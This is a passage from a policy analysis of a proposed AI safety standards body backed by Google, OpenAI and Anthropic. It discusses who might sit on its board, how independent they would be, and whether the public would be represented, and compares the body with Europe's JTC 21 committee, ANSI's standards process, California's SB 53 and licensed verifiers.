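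李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This spares them the early costs, but they could end up joining after three competitors have settled the tests, which worried some people in the industry. Hassabis's proposal to put open-source representatives on the board would help, provided they joined before the first standards were set.

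### Who would be in the room?

In his essay, Hassabis calls for independent technical experts on the board. In an interview with Axios, he described a board with an independent majority that included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, together with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. Google's June paper proposes "a combination of independent directors and industry representatives" but doesn't specify which group would have the majority.

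No reported list of SAFA's board exists to set beside these plans. 李 does name people whom the working group discussed as chief executive, chair or scientific adviser, and warns that some had not yet been approached and that others may have dropped out of consideration:

| Candidate | Background |
|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Venture capitalist; White House AI adviser until June 2026 |
| Arati Prabhakar | Head of the White House science office under President Biden |
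| Condoleezza Rice | Former secretary of state |
| David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
| Beth Barnes | Founder and chief executive of METR |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation board member; adviser to CAISI |

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies approached Krishnan about the top job, but it gives no source for this, so the claim is best treated as a rumour.

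The list is politically balanced and includes experts. None of the six works for the three companies, but not all are independent of them. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Barnes runs an organisation that has access to OpenAI and Anthropic only at their discretion, and that might need SAFA's approval to work as an auditor. Either could probably give excellent scientific advice, but calling them independent board members would be using the word loosely, much as FINRA does when it gives public seats to people who have recently left finance.

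Nobody on the list comes from a union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation. These were candidates for senior posts, so people from such groups may still join the board.

How board members are appointed will matter as much as how many seats each group gets. Suppose the board had 11 members: six independent experts, three people from the companies, and one each from the government and the open-source developers. The companies would need three allies to win a vote. If they chose the first six experts, and those experts chose their own successors, the companies could have a sympathetic majority for years without anyone breaking a rule. Letting scientific academies or a public agency name some of the experts would make this harder.

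A more open American process also exists. In June, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academics and civil society to join a new effort on the risks of frontier models. ANSI accredits the committee running the effort, so the committee must follow ANSI's rules on balance, objections and appeals. SAFA could adopt the committee's standards instead of writing rival ones. This would slow SAFA somewhat, and ANSI's rules did not stop oil companies from dominating the refinery committee, but critics would at least have an appeals procedure.

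### What would public members add?

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that a few executives and officials are deciding how much danger everyone else has to accept, and that any governing body must be representative, transparent and accountable. The article quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. It also cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place.

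The poll shows that many people want stricter control, but not that they want seats on a standards body or that public members would vote as the majority would. Altman's remark is stronger support for public seats. An expert can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, but a computer scientist has no special authority to judge whether the medical benefits justify that risk. The people who would bear the risk have at least as good a claim to decide.

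Defenders of an expert board can reply that most of SAFA's decisions would be narrower than this. Choosing between two ways of testing a safeguard takes technical knowledge many public members would lack. Some of the test material will also be too dangerous to show to a large committee. These are good reasons to let specialists design the tests, but weaker reasons to let only specialists decide what score is good enough or how much of the result the public may read.

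Hassabis writes that some questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". He is referring to questions about the economy after AGI (AI with all the abilities of the human mind) and about what gives life meaning. He doesn't say this about the standards body.

The body's scope could limit its public members' influence more than the voting rules do. Google's paper reserves its special regulator for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leaves jobs, children's safety and privacy to ordinary law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that this classification decides in advance which harms deserve attention. A union could win a seat on such a body and find that unemployment was excluded from the agenda. A narrow scope has some merit, because a body that took on every harm from AI would probably handle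 none of them well. With that scope, the most useful public members would be those with a stake in catastrophic risks, such as public health agencies and the operators of power grids and hospitals.

### Europe's committee: a seat without a vote

Europe has already given outsiders a formal place in writing AI standards through JTC 21, a committee run by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The committee writes standards to support the EU's AI Act, and a company that follows a standard the European Commission has accepted is presumed to meet the matching part of the law. Much of this work concerns sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, so the committee is not a direct counterpart to SAFA.

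European organisations that represent workers, consumers and the environment can attend its meetings, propose wording and comment on drafts, but they can't vote on whether to adopt a standard. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, cast the votes. A union that wants to influence those votes has to work through the national committees, where companies are well represented.

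The union had three votes on the American refinery committee and still lost. A European trade union federation has no votes, but EU law requires the standards organisations to let it take part, and the EU helps pay its costs. It is therefore less likely to stay away for lack of money, as environmental groups probably did from the oil industry's meetings.

Outsiders can also influence a standard by drafting it. James Gealy of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, co-edits the committee's standard on managing AI risks, according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). Editors have to carry out the committee's decisions, but they also turn vague agreements into specific wording, which often determines whether a provision uses "shall" or "should". Comparing successive drafts with the comments from each group would show how much the outsiders changed.

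This route favors groups that can afford a full-time expert. SAFA's founders could cheaply open it to other groups by endowing a fund for outside members with money the companies could not withdraw after a vote they disliked.

### What the law offers instead

The federal government's main step so far is an executive order from June 2026 on AI innovation and security. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas such as cyberattacks, so that it can learn of a danger before the public is exposed to it. But companies can refuse, and the findings may never become public. The export-control order against Anthropic the same month shows that the administration can compel a company, but it did so by improvising, and there was no agreed standard that the company could have met beforehand.

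California has gone further with SB 53, a September 2025 law on frontier models. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, to report serious incidents to the state, and not to punish whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators.

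SB 53 and SAFA could therefore complement each other. Under SB 53, California can punish a developer for breaking its criteria, but the developer writes those criteria itself. SAFA would write common criteria but has no reported power to punish anyone. If developers put SAFA's standards into the frameworks they publish in California, a breach could become a breach of state law. The yearly audit that Google proposed would provide evidence of any breach. However, a developer could later remove the standards from its framework, as long as it did so publicly.

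A third approach is to license the assessors. Under proposals for independent verification organisations, a government would set safety goals and license private bodies to check whether developers meet them. A developer that passed would typically get some protection if someone later sued over harm from its model. The government would not need to employ many AI experts itself, and it could withdraw a licence from a verifier that did poor work.

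Competition between verifiers is meant to improve testing methods, but it could also make them more lenient. If developers choose and pay their verifier, they have the same reason to seek a lenient one as the factories in Gujarat had, and the legal protection strengthens that incentive. A certificate from a lax assessment would also weaken the court case of anyone harmed by the model. A government could reduce this risk by assigning verifiers and rechecking their work, as in the Gujarat trial, though it would need enough qualified verifiers to choose from.
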